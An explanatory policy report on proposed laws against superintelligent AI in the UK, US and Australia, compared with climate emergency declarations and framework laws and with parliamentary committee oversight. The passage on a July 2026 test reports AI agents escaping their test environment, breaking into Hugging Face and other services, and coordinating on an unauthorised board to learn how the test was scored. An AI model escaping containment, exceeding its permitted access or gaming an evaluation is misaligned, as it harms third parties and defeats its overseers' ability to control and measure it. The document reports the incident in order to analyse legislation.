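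Some of these categories are very broad. A program that trades shares profitably on its own might have the financial skill. The list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes all vehicles.

The strictest of these rules would make it an offence to intentionally work towards automating AI research, with the same maximum penalty as for building a superintelligence. The offence would cover AI systems that choose research questions, design or train other systems, or run whole projects, unless a person approves the aims and methods before each important stage. Laboratories already use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to write and test code, so the rule could affect their current work.

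### Powers and penalties

An individual who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence could go to prison for life. Recklessness would be enough to convict someone of development. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would normally have to order the destruction of the model and everything used to build it. Employees who took part would be liable too, unless they could show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

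Inspectors could enter business premises and require a developer to let them test its models. They could also bar the developer from watching the test or keeping a copy of it, presumably so that it could not train its next model to pass.

The Home Secretary would have two ways to order a person or company to stop an activity. A suspension notice would require a reasonable belief that the recipient had broken the law or was likely to, and that the activity could contribute to a superintelligence. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction without any breach if one of the four skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that endangered national security. A direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. The draft provides no specific right of appeal against either order. The recipient could still seek judicial review,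 but judges would decide whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully and would usually not reassess the danger.

The bill would give one minister a great deal of discretion. Both chambers would have to approve any addition to the list of skills, but most other regulations would stand unless one chamber voted against them, which very rarely happens. The draft also contains mistakes. For example, the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment. A committee would normally correct such errors if the bill reached that stage.

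The bill would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in the UK, so it would also require the government to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections. The government would have to hold a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament. The reporting duty may be more useful than the duty to seek a treaty, because members could question ministers about specific objectives and meetings, while no court could make other countries agree. The draft requires engagement with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It leaves contact with China to the minister's judgement, although a worldwide ban would achieve little without China.

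### A test case from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that the models escaped the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other services.

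After an investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

Suppose OpenAI had done all this in London, with the bill in force. The draft is clear on the first few points. The agents were AI systems, and they showed the first of the four precursor skills by gaining unauthorised access to computer systems. OpenAI's staff had set up the test, but the published accounts do not suggest that anyone directed the break-in.

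The agents were probably not a superintelligence under the draft's definition, because they defeated the security of private companies, which are not among the four authorities, and did no known serious damage to British security. But the definition concerns what a system *can* do, and a single attack does not show the limit of its abilities. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a police database. The draft does not specify how much such access would be enough. It is also unclear whether 700 cooperating agents are one system or 700, and a court that assessed each agent separately might find them all too weak to qualify.

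OpenAI could still have been liable, because the main offence covers "facilitating" a superintelligence as well as building one. Under the draft, deliberately training a model to be materially better at hacking counts as facilitating. If the skill was a by-product of training the model to program, the court would presume a substantial risk and ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. A company could commit an offence punishable by life imprisonment long before anyone had built a superintelligence. A British security firm that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks might also commit this offence.

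The bill would probably not have applied, because OpenAI is an American company and nothing in the published accounts shows that a substantial part of the work was done in Britain.

### How a private member's bill moves through the Commons

Sobel used the ten-minute rule. On most Tuesdays and Wednesdays, it lets one member speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill and another speak for up to ten minutes against it. The House then decides whether the first member can introduce the bill. The slot appeals to members because it comes early in the day's main business, when there is an audience. On 8 September it fell between a ministerial statement on online safety and the final Commons stages of a health bill, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026).

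The bill then needs a second reading, a debate and vote on its general purpose. A committee examines the text in detail, the whole House considers it again, and the Lords go through similar stages. Private members' bills normally get only thirteen Fridays in a session, and members who win places in an annual ballot get priority on most of them.

The House stops debating these bills at 2.30 on a Friday afternoon, and opponents can prevent a vote by talking until then. To force one, supporters need at least 100 members to vote for ending the debate, on a day when many are in their constituencies. A bill not reached by 2.30 can still go forward without a debate, but a single shout of "Object" stops it. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows several bills failing this way in succession, including one on the Bank of England's inflation targets. A bill with the same title was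 back on the list in November 2026.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November and was twelfth of the 28 private members' bills on UK Parliament's agenda for that day. The agenda does not record the outcome, but the bill could have advanced only if the House had dealt with the eleven bills ahead of it in five hours or if nobody had objected, and the government opposed it. Fifteen of the other bills reappeared on the agenda for 4 December, but Sobel's did not.

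Between 2010 and 2024, roughly five to two dozen of the hundred or more private members' bills in each full session became law. Most of the successful Commons bills came from the ballot. By contrast, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament*. Private members' bills abolished the death penalty for murder in 1965 and relaxed the abortion law in 1967, but both needed extra time from the government.

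Members often introduce bills they expect to fail, to draw attention to a subject (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Sobel's bill also made the government take a position. On the day he introduced it, ministers refused to back a ban but said they were "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Peers cannot vote in the Commons, so the signatories could not have supplied the 100 votes needed to end a Friday debate.

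### The kill switch

Sobel has also proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattack and extends them to data centres. The amendment would have given the government a last-resort power, which supporters call a kill switch, to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Sobel told a newspaper that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Members of the House of Lords have also proposed amendments, according to Mondaq. Because these proposals are amendments to a government bill, they do not need a Friday slot.

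The amendment has its own definition of superintelligence, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* as systems that can compromise national security autonomously, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The July agents clearly escaped oversight and may have been able to compromise national security, but they did not come close to upending international stability, so they would not qualify if a system must meet all three conditions. Sobel has put two definitions before the same Parliament, and neither clearly covers the incident that campaigners cite most often.

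According to OpenAI's report on that incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A minister with a kill switch would not have known which data centre to shut down until a week after the attack ended. A British switch would also have been useless if the agents were running on machines abroad. Even if a minister knew the right data centre, they would hesitate to shut it down because it may also run hospital records and payment systems. The power would be most useful against a model that runs in a few known locations and is still causing harm.

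On 7 September Andrew Gee, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced a private member's bill that would require developers to build a mechanism for restricting, suspending or shutting down certain advanced AI systems, and would allow the government to intervene in serious cases. The bill would also halt the construction of new AI data centres until parliament had put safeguards in place and voted to end the halt, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. The halt would probably make the bill harder to pass, though it also persuaded rural members who are worried about water and electricity to listen to Gee. The House had not scheduled any further debate on the bill when the newspaper reported on it.

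### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. Both bills went to committee. They are more drastic than Sobel's because they would also stop much of current AI development.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval for each new system. The department could order a dangerous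 system disconnected from the internet or disabled (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI able to seriously damage national security by defeating the state's own authorities | AI that surpasses humans across most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Effect on current AI | Limits on four skills and on automated AI research | A pause on all development above the computing threshold |
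| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary | A new cabinet-level department |
| Heaviest penalties | Life imprisonment; fines of 10% of worldwide turnover or more | 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of the company |
| Other countries | A duty to seek a worldwide ban | International agreements, backed by export controls |

The American definition is easier to understand but may cover too much. According to MeriTalk, the sponsors' summary refers to AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that current models already meet that description.

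The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted. The Democrats have since won both chambers, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). President Trump could still veto it. The bill would introduce mandatory licensing of new models, which one of his executive orders rules out. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

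Members who reject prohibition could instead support the FRONTIER Act, the oversight bill that Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored. It would suit those who think the government needs to know more about these systems before it decides what to forbid. Supporters of a ban reply that developers could build a dangerous system in the meantime.

### For and against a ban

Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. If he is right, and the first failure could be irreversible, Parliament cannot wait for victims before acting, as it did with landmines. Some people who build these systems agree with him. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, considers an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. Such employees know the work better than most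 legislators, though a few of them do not represent the industry.

Supporters also distrust voluntary promises. Sanders's office complained that AI companies had said they would pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. This was an exaggeration, because OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in August, although the company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

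Critics think the definitions are too vague to enforce. Supporters can reply that criminal law has many open terms, such as "reckless", which judges have clarified over many cases. But a ban on superintelligence can't rely on that process, because even one violation would mean it had failed. The rules on precursors are a better answer, because a minister can set specific tests and revise them as the science improves. These rules also restrict current research, however, and supporters would have to justify that restriction separately.

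Another objection is that a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits. Sobel accepts that AI promises a great deal for science and medicine, and Sanders has acknowledged its value in research and healthcare. Sobel answers that nobody could use a superintelligence as a tool. This is a reasonable defence of the ban, but a weaker one of the measures around it. The American pause would also stop large models meant for medical research. It would last until the new department was fully staffed, so a president or Congress could prolong it by leaving posts empty or unfunded.

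The hardest objection to a national ban is that development would move abroad. The Belgian arms industry made the same argument about its rockets, but it is stronger for AI, because Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could train its models elsewhere, and a superintelligence built in California would threaten Britain as much as one built at home. ControlAI presents the British bill as a first step towards an international agreement, and a country that has accepted a ban itself can more credibly ask others to follow. An American ban would cover many of the leading laboratories, but not the Chinese ones. Supporters can reply that no country gains from being the first to build something it cannot control. That will persuade only governments that share their view of the danger, and a government that expected to keep control might treat a rival's ban as an opportunity.

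## Climate emergency declarations and climate framework laws

Nearly everyone adds to climate change by driving, heating a home or eating beef, so no parliament could ban all these activities as it might ban a bomblet or a product that only a few companies could make. Legislators have instead tried to commit governments to decades of work. Some chambers have declared a climate emergency, often in a single afternoon. Others have passed a framework law, a statute that sets long-term targets and duties for governments and lets later ministers choose the measures. The two approaches can be compared in Britain, where Parliament passed a framework law in 2008 and the House of Commons declared an emergency in 2019.

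### An emergency without emergency powers

A state of emergency changes what the executive may lawfully do. In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers facing a serious emergency to make regulations that override most statutes. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both chambers approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Spain's constitution provides for three exceptional states, each with its own rules. *Is Climate Emergency a Constitutional Emergency?* (Gallarati, 2023) compares such arrangements and finds that they all depend on necessity, urgency and a limited duration.

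A climate emergency declaration is normally a resolution asking the executive to act, and it gives ministers no emergency powers. Spain's Congress of Deputies declared an "estado de emergencia climática" (state of climate emergency) in September 2019. Despite the similar name, this is not one of the exceptional states in the Spanish constitution.

Climate emergency declarations began in local government. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *New Zealand's Climate Emergency*, Green councillor Trent McCarthy tabled the first one in Darebin, Melbourne, in December 2016. National parliaments took up the practice after October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero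 around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. School strikes and street protests followed the report, and most national declarations date from the next two years.

By May 2023, campaigners had counted 2,335 climate emergency declarations by local and national bodies. According to Gallarati, these bodies included 18 national legislatures. News reports put the number of countries at more than 30 as early as 2020, perhaps because some lists count every EU member after the European Parliament's declaration of November 2019.

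### The House of Commons, 1 May 2019

Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour opposition, moved the British motion. He could do so because the Commons reserves some days in each session for subjects the opposition chooses, including 17 for the largest opposition party (UK Parliament, *The most important issue of our time*, 2019).

His text, printed in Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), the official record, declared "an environment and climate emergency" and cited the IPCC's figures. It then called on the government to do several things:

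- raise the targets in the Climate Change Act 2008 so that the UK would reach net zero before 2050
- set ambitious short-term targets for renewable energy and low-carbon transport
- develop green jobs while protecting workers in polluting industries
- put forward, within six months, urgent proposals to restore nature and create a zero-waste economy

It also criticised the government for halving the budget of Natural England, the conservation agency. Corbyn told members that "Parliament rarely leads change" and hoped that declaring first would start a wave of action in other parliaments.

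The Commons approved the motion without a vote, even though the motion attacked cuts made by the Conservative government. Theresa May, the prime minister, decided not to have her whips (the members who organise a party's votes) order Conservatives to vote against it, because the party was concentrating on the next day's local elections, according to edie (2019), an environmental news service. Michael Gove, the environment secretary, agreed that the situation was an emergency but, as RNZ (2019) reported, did not back the demand to declare one. The lack of opposition is therefore poor evidence of how many members supported the motion's requests.

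Immediately afterwards, a member asked the Speaker how the House could make sure the government acted. The answer was through the ordinary scrutiny of government, "otherwise known as continuing debate" (Parallel Parliament, *Environment and Climate Change Debate*, 2019).

### Ireland, Canada, France and New Zealand

| Country | Date | Vote | What the text committed the country to |
|---|---|---|---|
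| Ireland | 9 May 2019 | None taken | A committee's report with more than 40 priority recommendations |
| Canada | 17 June 2019 | 186 to 63 | Its existing target under the Paris Agreement, and deeper cuts |
| France | September 2019 | Part of a statute | A new energy law before July 2023 and then every five years |
| New Zealand | 2 December 2020 | 76 to 43 | No specific policy |

The Dáil, Ireland's lower house, declared a climate emergency by amending a government motion to "take note of" a report by an all-party committee on climate action. A Green deputy had objected that reports noted in this way were usually ignored. Fianna Fáil, the main opposition party, moved an amendment replacing those words with "declares a climate and biodiversity emergency and accepts and endorses", and members agreed to it without a vote. One deputy complained that only nine of the 158 members had attended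 the debate, and by the end none of the amendment's proposers was in the room, according to the Oireachtas record *Report entitled 'Climate Change'* (2019). The responsible minister, Richard Bruton, welcomed the sense of urgency but said that this was not the kind of emergency in which a minister receives special powers.

Two weeks later, the same deputies were arguing over what their declaration meant. In the Oireachtas (2019) debate, Timmy Dooley of Fianna Fáil said the Taoiseach (the prime minister) had since called it "a mere symbolic gesture". He pointed out that the motion had also endorsed a detailed report, and asked whether the government would follow all its recommendations and deadlines. Bruton promised only to seek to integrate them. Another deputy, Richard Boyd Barrett, asked in writing whether the government would now back a bill to stop issuing licences for fossil fuel extraction.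 The declaration did not mention licences, so it could not settle the question.

In Canada, the government itself moved the motion, which called climate change "a real and urgent crisis" and declared a national emergency (House of Commons of Canada, *Vote No. 1366*, 2019). A proposed amendment instead described an urgent global problem that needed global solutions. Liberals, New Democrats, Greens and the Bloc Québécois supported the government's wording, and the Conservatives opposed it. The leaders of all three major parties missed the vote, according to CFNR, a First Nations radio network.

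The next day the cabinet re-approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline, which carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. The government had bought the pipeline in 2018. Critics called the approval hypocritical, and the government answered that it would spend the proceeds on clean energy. The approval did not breach the motion, which called for lower emissions within Canada's Paris commitments and did not mention pipelines or oil exports. Under the Commons' rules, as quoted by Global News, a resolution is "a declaration of opinion or purpose" and is not binding.

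The French parliament took the more unusual step of writing the phrase "ecological and climate emergency" into a statute. An article added to the Energy Code in 2019 requires parliament to respond to that emergency by passing a law that sets energy policy objectives, first before 1 July 2023 and then every five years. Parliament missed the 2023 deadline and nobody was penalised, as it is difficult to punish a parliament for failing to legislate.

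New Zealand's Labour government put a motion to declare a climate emergency to the vote in late 2020, with the support of the Greens and the Māori Party. Parliament split along party lines (Perry, 2020, *New Zealand symbolically declares climate emergency*). The page-long motion contained no specific policy, so the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, surprised the opposition by announcing one in her speech. Government bodies would become carbon neutral by 2025, partly by replacing coal boilers and buying electric cars (RNZ, 2020, *Climate specifics in a general motion*). Stuart Smith, a National Party member, accepted the goal of net zero by 2050 but dismissed the declaration as "virtue signalling".

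On the same day in Australia, the Greens asked the House of Representatives to set aside its normal business for their climate emergency bill. The government's side defeated the request, with 63 members voting against it, according to a record copied by Climate Emergency Declaration, a campaign website. Procedural votes like this usually allow a majority to avoid voting on a proposal it dislikes.

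### What happened because of them

Britain adopted a legal target of net zero by 2050 eight weeks after Corbyn's motion, but the vote itself probably made little difference. Ministers had asked their advisers, the Climate Change Committee, for a recommendation on net zero in October 2018, six months before the motion. The committee published its advice on 2 May 2019, the day after the debate, so it had clearly finished the work before the debate. Theresa May announced the new target in June. It differs slightly from the motion, which called for net zero *before* 2050. The protests that led to the declaration may have encouraged May to act quickly on the committee's advice.

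The request for proposals on nature within six months has a similar history. The government introduced an Environment Bill in October 2019, just inside the deadline, but it had already published a draft of important parts of the bill in December 2018.

Stacey (2022), in *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations*, examined 16 national, regional and city governments in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most had not written a separate plan to respond to their declaration but mentioned it in plans already under way, and some later climate measures did not refer to it at all. None had used exceptional powers. Stacey concluded that it was hard to tell what difference, if any, the declarations had made to business as usual. She did find some promising cases, such as Scotland, which moved its proposed net zero date from 2050 to 2045 after its First Minister declared an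 emergency. However, the Climate Change Committee's report of 2 May also recommended 2045 for Scotland, so the declaration may not have caused the change.

City declarations offer better evidence of direct effects. Vancouver's declaration required the city to draw up a carbon budget, a cap on its total emissions over a period, based on its share of what the world could still emit. The council could give this instruction to its own staff, whereas a national chamber that passes a resolution relies on ministers to act, and they can ignore it.

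Gallarati was more dismissive. He found no sign that emissions in the declaring countries had departed significantly from their earlier trend, and thought governments would have adopted the resulting plans anyway. The warning is fair, but emissions are a poor test over so short a period, because power stations and boilers last for decades and the pandemic disrupted emissions everywhere within months of most declarations.

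A better test would compare places that declared an emergency with similar places that did not. Stacey's sample doesn't allow this because it contains only places that declared. Even a large comparison could mislead, because the councils and parliaments that declare are usually the ones that already cared about the climate, and that concern might explain both the declaration and any faster fall in emissions. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying close votes, where a few members decided whether the text passed, but many national chambers approved their declarations without a vote or by a wide margin.

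New Zealand's emissions in 2024 were the lowest since 1998, and the climate minister, Simon Watts, credited households and businesses rather than government policy (Carbon News, 2026). Watts was hardly neutral, since his party had voted against the declaration and he favoured a hands-off approach. Supporters of the declaration would find it just as hard to prove that their motion caused any of the fall.

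Imitation is the easiest effect to trace. New Zealand's motion cited the 1,800 jurisdictions that had already declared an emergency as a reason for joining them, and Quebec's National Assembly relied almost entirely on the fact that others had acted. The wave Corbyn had hoped for did follow, but it consisted mostly of further declarations.

Stacey wrote in 2022 that judges had yet to rule on a climate emergency declaration. They had already ruled on climate statutes, as in July 2020, when Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the government's climate plan because it was too vague to satisfy a 2015 law. Ireland's 2019 emergency declaration was far more dramatic than that law, but the law specified what a plan had to contain.

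### Dangerous or merely empty?

Critics of these declarations partly contradict each other, since some think the declarations do nothing and others worry about what they could lead to.

In *Climate Emergency Politics is Dangerous*, the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme (2019) warns that emergencies promise to mobilise a whole society against a threat but can also threaten constitutional rights and justify suspending normal politics. He also thinks the word "emergency" narrows people's attention to a single priority, when societies have to deal with climate change alongside poverty and the loss of species. Other scholars point out that governments have used states of emergency to oppress people. Some Indigenous scholars fear that governments will use climate urgency to push energy projects onto their land.

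Gallarati objects that climate change does not fit the legal category of an emergency. An emergency power lets a government depart from the normal order for a while to restore it, as after a flood. Climate change will last for generations, and dealing with it requires permanent changes to how people live. A government that claimed emergency powers until it had solved the problem might never give them back. He recalls an older warning by the German lawyer Michael Kloepfer about an "ecodictatorship", in which experts override parliament and individual rights because science supposedly leaves no choice.

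Supporters reply that no declaration so far has done this. In the Irish debate, Bruton ruled out special powers, and the European Parliament stated in its declaration that no emergency should erode democratic institutions. Stacey adds that several governments consulted the public more widely afterwards, for instance through citizens' assemblies. She also argues that lawyers who study disasters already treat emergency management as routine work, with plans, drills and clear responsibilities, so using ordinary powers need not be a failure.

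These replies work for a resolution that grants no power. They are less reassuring in the United States, where a president who declares a national emergency can use emergency powers contained in dozens of statutes. In 2021 Representative Earl Blumenauer introduced a bill to have the president declare a climate emergency under that system, whereas a 2019 resolution by Bernie Sanders had excluded such powers. Gallarati worries that governments may never give these powers back, and the count he cites of 41 US national emergencies still in force in April 2023 gives that worry some basis. The danger of a declaration therefore depends on whether it gives the executive a power. If it does not, the danger is mostly that people will think parliament has solved a problem when it has not.

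### How the Climate Change Act came about

The British framework law also started outside government. In 2005 the campaign group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would make ministers cut emissions every year. The group drafted a bill, which members of the three main parties presented to the Commons. Supporters wrote to their MPs asking them to sign an early day motion, a kind of petition for members that the House almost never debates. Eventually 412 of the 646 MPs signed it, whereas the recent letter in favour of banning superintelligence had just over 70 signatures from both chambers.

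That motion was as powerless as Corbyn's, but it was attached to a specific bill and showed ministers that the bill could pass. The Conservatives, under David Cameron, were also demanding a law, so Labour risked looking less green than its main rival. The government announced its own bill in late 2006. While Parliament was considering it, ministers raised the 2050 target for cutting emissions below 1990 levels from 60% to at least 80%. The Commons gave the bill final approval in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

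The IPU's guidance on climate legislation uses the Act as an example of a national framework. It cites a World Bank count of more than 30 countries, plus the EU, that had adopted such laws. The details vary considerably. Mexico's law, for instance, penalises people who fail to supply required information and mandates an evaluation of climate policy at least every two years. None of these countries had all twelve elements that the World Bank lists as necessary for a complete framework.

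### How the Act works

A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a minister who expects to be in office for two years. The Act therefore divides the time into five-year periods, each with its own carbon budget. The first budget, for 2008 to 2012, allowed the equivalent of 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 604 million a year. The sixth, for 2033 to 2037, allows 965 million tonnes, or about 193 million a year, even though it is the first to include Britain's share of international flights and shipping. Because the limit applies to the whole period, lower emissions in other years can make up for a cold winter. Governments can also borrow up to 1% of the next budget.

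The process goes like this:

1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends the size of a budget.
2. Ministers propose a figure about twelve years before the period starts, and both chambers vote on it. If the figure differs from the advice, ministers must publish their reasons.
3. Ministers then have to prepare policies that will keep emissions within the budget, and report to Parliament on what these are.
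4. Every June the committee reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must reply by mid-October.
5. If emissions exceed a budget, ministers have to tell Parliament how they will make up the excess later.

The Act does not specify which policies to use, so a government can choose, for example, to build wind farms or nuclear reactors, tax petrol, or subsidise insulation. This is probably why so many members who disagreed about energy could vote for it. They postponed their arguments over policy, and the Act set a timetable for returning to them.

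The Act also lets ministers change its main target if climate science or international policy has changed significantly, provided they first take the committee's advice and both chambers approve. May's government did this in June 2019 with an order that replaced "80%" with "100%" and left nearly everything else alone. The Commons debated the order for about an hour and a half on 24 June and approved it without a vote, as it had Corbyn's motion, but this time the result was law. Some critics fairly complained that ninety minutes was far too little for a change that would affect nearly every home and business. A framework law makes it easy to raise a target because the difficult choices, such as those about boilers and cars, come later.

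### Whether it reduced emissions

By 2024 British emissions were roughly half their 1990 level, and the country had met its first three carbon budgets. Some of this would have happened without the Act. The 2008 financial crisis reduced output and made the first budget easy to meet, and heavy industry had been leaving Britain for decades. Coal provided about two fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in 2024. A carbon tax on power companies, European pollution rules and cheaper wind power did much to bring this about. The Act may still have helped indirectly if its budgets led ministers to adopt or keep such policies.

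Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed people with experience of the Act for *The Impact of Strategic Climate Legislation* (2021). The interviewees said it had improved political debate and helped to clean up electricity, but had done less for transport and buildings. Many of them worked in climate policy and may have been inclined to think well of its central law.

Statistical studies can cover many laws but reveal less about any single one. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), Shaikh Eskander and Fankhauser compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They estimated that each new climate law reduced a country's annual carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% during the first three years and by 1.79% after that. The study counted many kinds of climate law, not only framework laws. It controlled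 for lasting differences between countries, but a change in public mood might lead a country both to pass a law and to cut its emissions, so the true effect could be smaller.

In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, and the strategy did not tell Parliament about the shortfall. The judge ordered ministers to produce a better report. Campaigners challenged the new plan and won again in 2024, because the minister had approved it on the assumption that every policy would succeed in full. Neither judgment required a particular policy, but each forced the government to redo its plan, which a lawsuit based on Corbyn's motion could not have done.

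### Repeal, and weakening without repeal

The Act had near-unanimous support for more than a decade. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won power, arguing that its targets made energy expensive. May, whose government had introduced the stricter target, criticised the promise. Reform UK, the party to the right of the Conservatives, also wants to abandon net zero. Labour supports the Act and has the majority, so repeal would have to wait for a new parliament. A new government would then need to pass a statute through both chambers, whereas it could drop the 2019 declaration without doing anything. Passing the statute would take months of public debate, during which the committee could publish its view of the consequences.

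New Zealand's experience suggests that a government can weaken a climate framework law without repealing it. Parliament passed the Zero Carbon Act, modelled partly on the British law, a year before its climate emergency declaration. The National Party, now back in government, has said it will not repeal the act. The party's critics told RNZ (2025) that undermining the law was no better than repealing it. Ministers had removed actions from the national emissions plan, which Watts defended as lawful and cost-effective. In October 2025 the government also announced a lower target for cutting methane emissions. The Climate Change Commission could object, and ministers had to reply to its reports, but they were free to disagree.

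Ardern's promise of a carbon-neutral public sector was more fragile because it rested only on an announcement. In July 2024, before the target year began, officials sent Watts a briefing called *Removing the 2025 neutrality goal from the Carbon Neutral Government Programme* (Ministry for the Environment, 2024). A Ministry for the Environment budget paper included a cut to the money for running the programme. The duty to report emissions was more durable. All 69 organisations in the programme's first two groups still reported in 2025, according to the ministry's *2025 Emissions and Reductions Tranche 1 & 2* (2026).

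### What makes a commitment last

The government promises that still constrained ministers some years later combined a numerical target that outsiders could check, a deadline, an independent reviewer and a rule that made the government answer in public. Leaving out any one of these weakens the others. The French law had a date but no one to enforce it. Canada's motion referred to the Paris target, but the chamber appointed nobody to judge whether the government was meeting it. Canada's parliament corrected this in 2021 with a statute requiring targets, plans and progress reports on the way to net zero in 2050. Ireland passed five-year carbon budgets into law the same year, as its committee had recommended before the Dáil declared a climate emergency.

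Even the British design has a weakness that its admirers tend to overlook. Ministers set each carbon budget about twelve years ahead, and hardly any of them will still be in office when it takes effect, so they can take credit for an ambitious figure and leave the unpopular measures to their successors. The annual report and the threat of a court case reduce this temptation, but I doubt any statute could remove it.

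### Nothing comparable yet for AI

No entry in the May 2026 version of the IPU's list of parliamentary action on AI describes an emergency declaration or a law with a long-term target for reducing extreme risk, though a chamber may have voted on one since then. Senator Sanders has called AI a national emergency, but he was giving his own opinion.

A parliament could pass an AI emergency resolution quickly, and other parliaments might well copy it, but it would have a weaker basis than the climate declarations. The British and New Zealand motions both cited the IPCC's figures for 2030 and 2050, which gave members who knew little about climate science a specific target to refer to. AI researchers have no such agreed figure, so a resolution would probably call for "urgent action" and leave ministers to decide what that meant.

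South Korea's AI law is officially a framework act, and Japan's resembles one. Both require the government to draw up national plans, but neither sets a target for reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Sobel's draft bill against superintelligence comes closer to a climate framework law, because ministers would have to report every year on their efforts to secure a worldwide ban. But it sets no date for reaching an agreement and creates no independent committee to judge whether the government is trying hard enough. Its emergency directions, which would let a minister halt a company's work, are much closer to real emergency powers than anything in the climate declarations, so Hulme's objection would apply more strongly to them.

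Legislators drafting a framework law for AI would struggle most to set a numerical limit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a country can add up its emissions and compare the total with a limit, but there is no agreed unit for adding up the danger from different AI models. Parliament could first appoint an independent committee to assess the most capable systems, give it access to the companies' test results, and require ministers to respond to its findings within a few weeks. The committee could propose measurable limits later, as tests improve. The five-year periods used in some climate laws would be far too long for AI, because developers release new leading models several times a year.

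## Oversight by committees, inquiries and technical advisers

Requiring annual reports achieves little unless someone reads them and questions the minister. In most parliaments committees do this, and they can start before there is any law to enforce. In October 2026 legislators in Sydney and London questioned frontier AI companies and obtained some awkward admissions. Committees also need advisers who understand the technology, and parliaments have spent little on them.

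### How an inquiry works

A select committee in the House of Commons normally chooses its own subjects, within the work of the department it monitors. It publishes a call for evidence, to which anyone can respond in writing. Its members question witnesses in public, agree on a report in private and publish it with recommendations. By convention, the government replies within two months. Committees in Australia and Canada work in much the same way.

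In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which monitors the British business department, used a faster version of this procedure. On 22 September it published its letters to four companies and some of the questions they could expect, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The questions included whether the law should require safety tests before a model's release and whether companies would accept a duty to report evidence that human control might be failing. The companies had a week to confirm that they would attend, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

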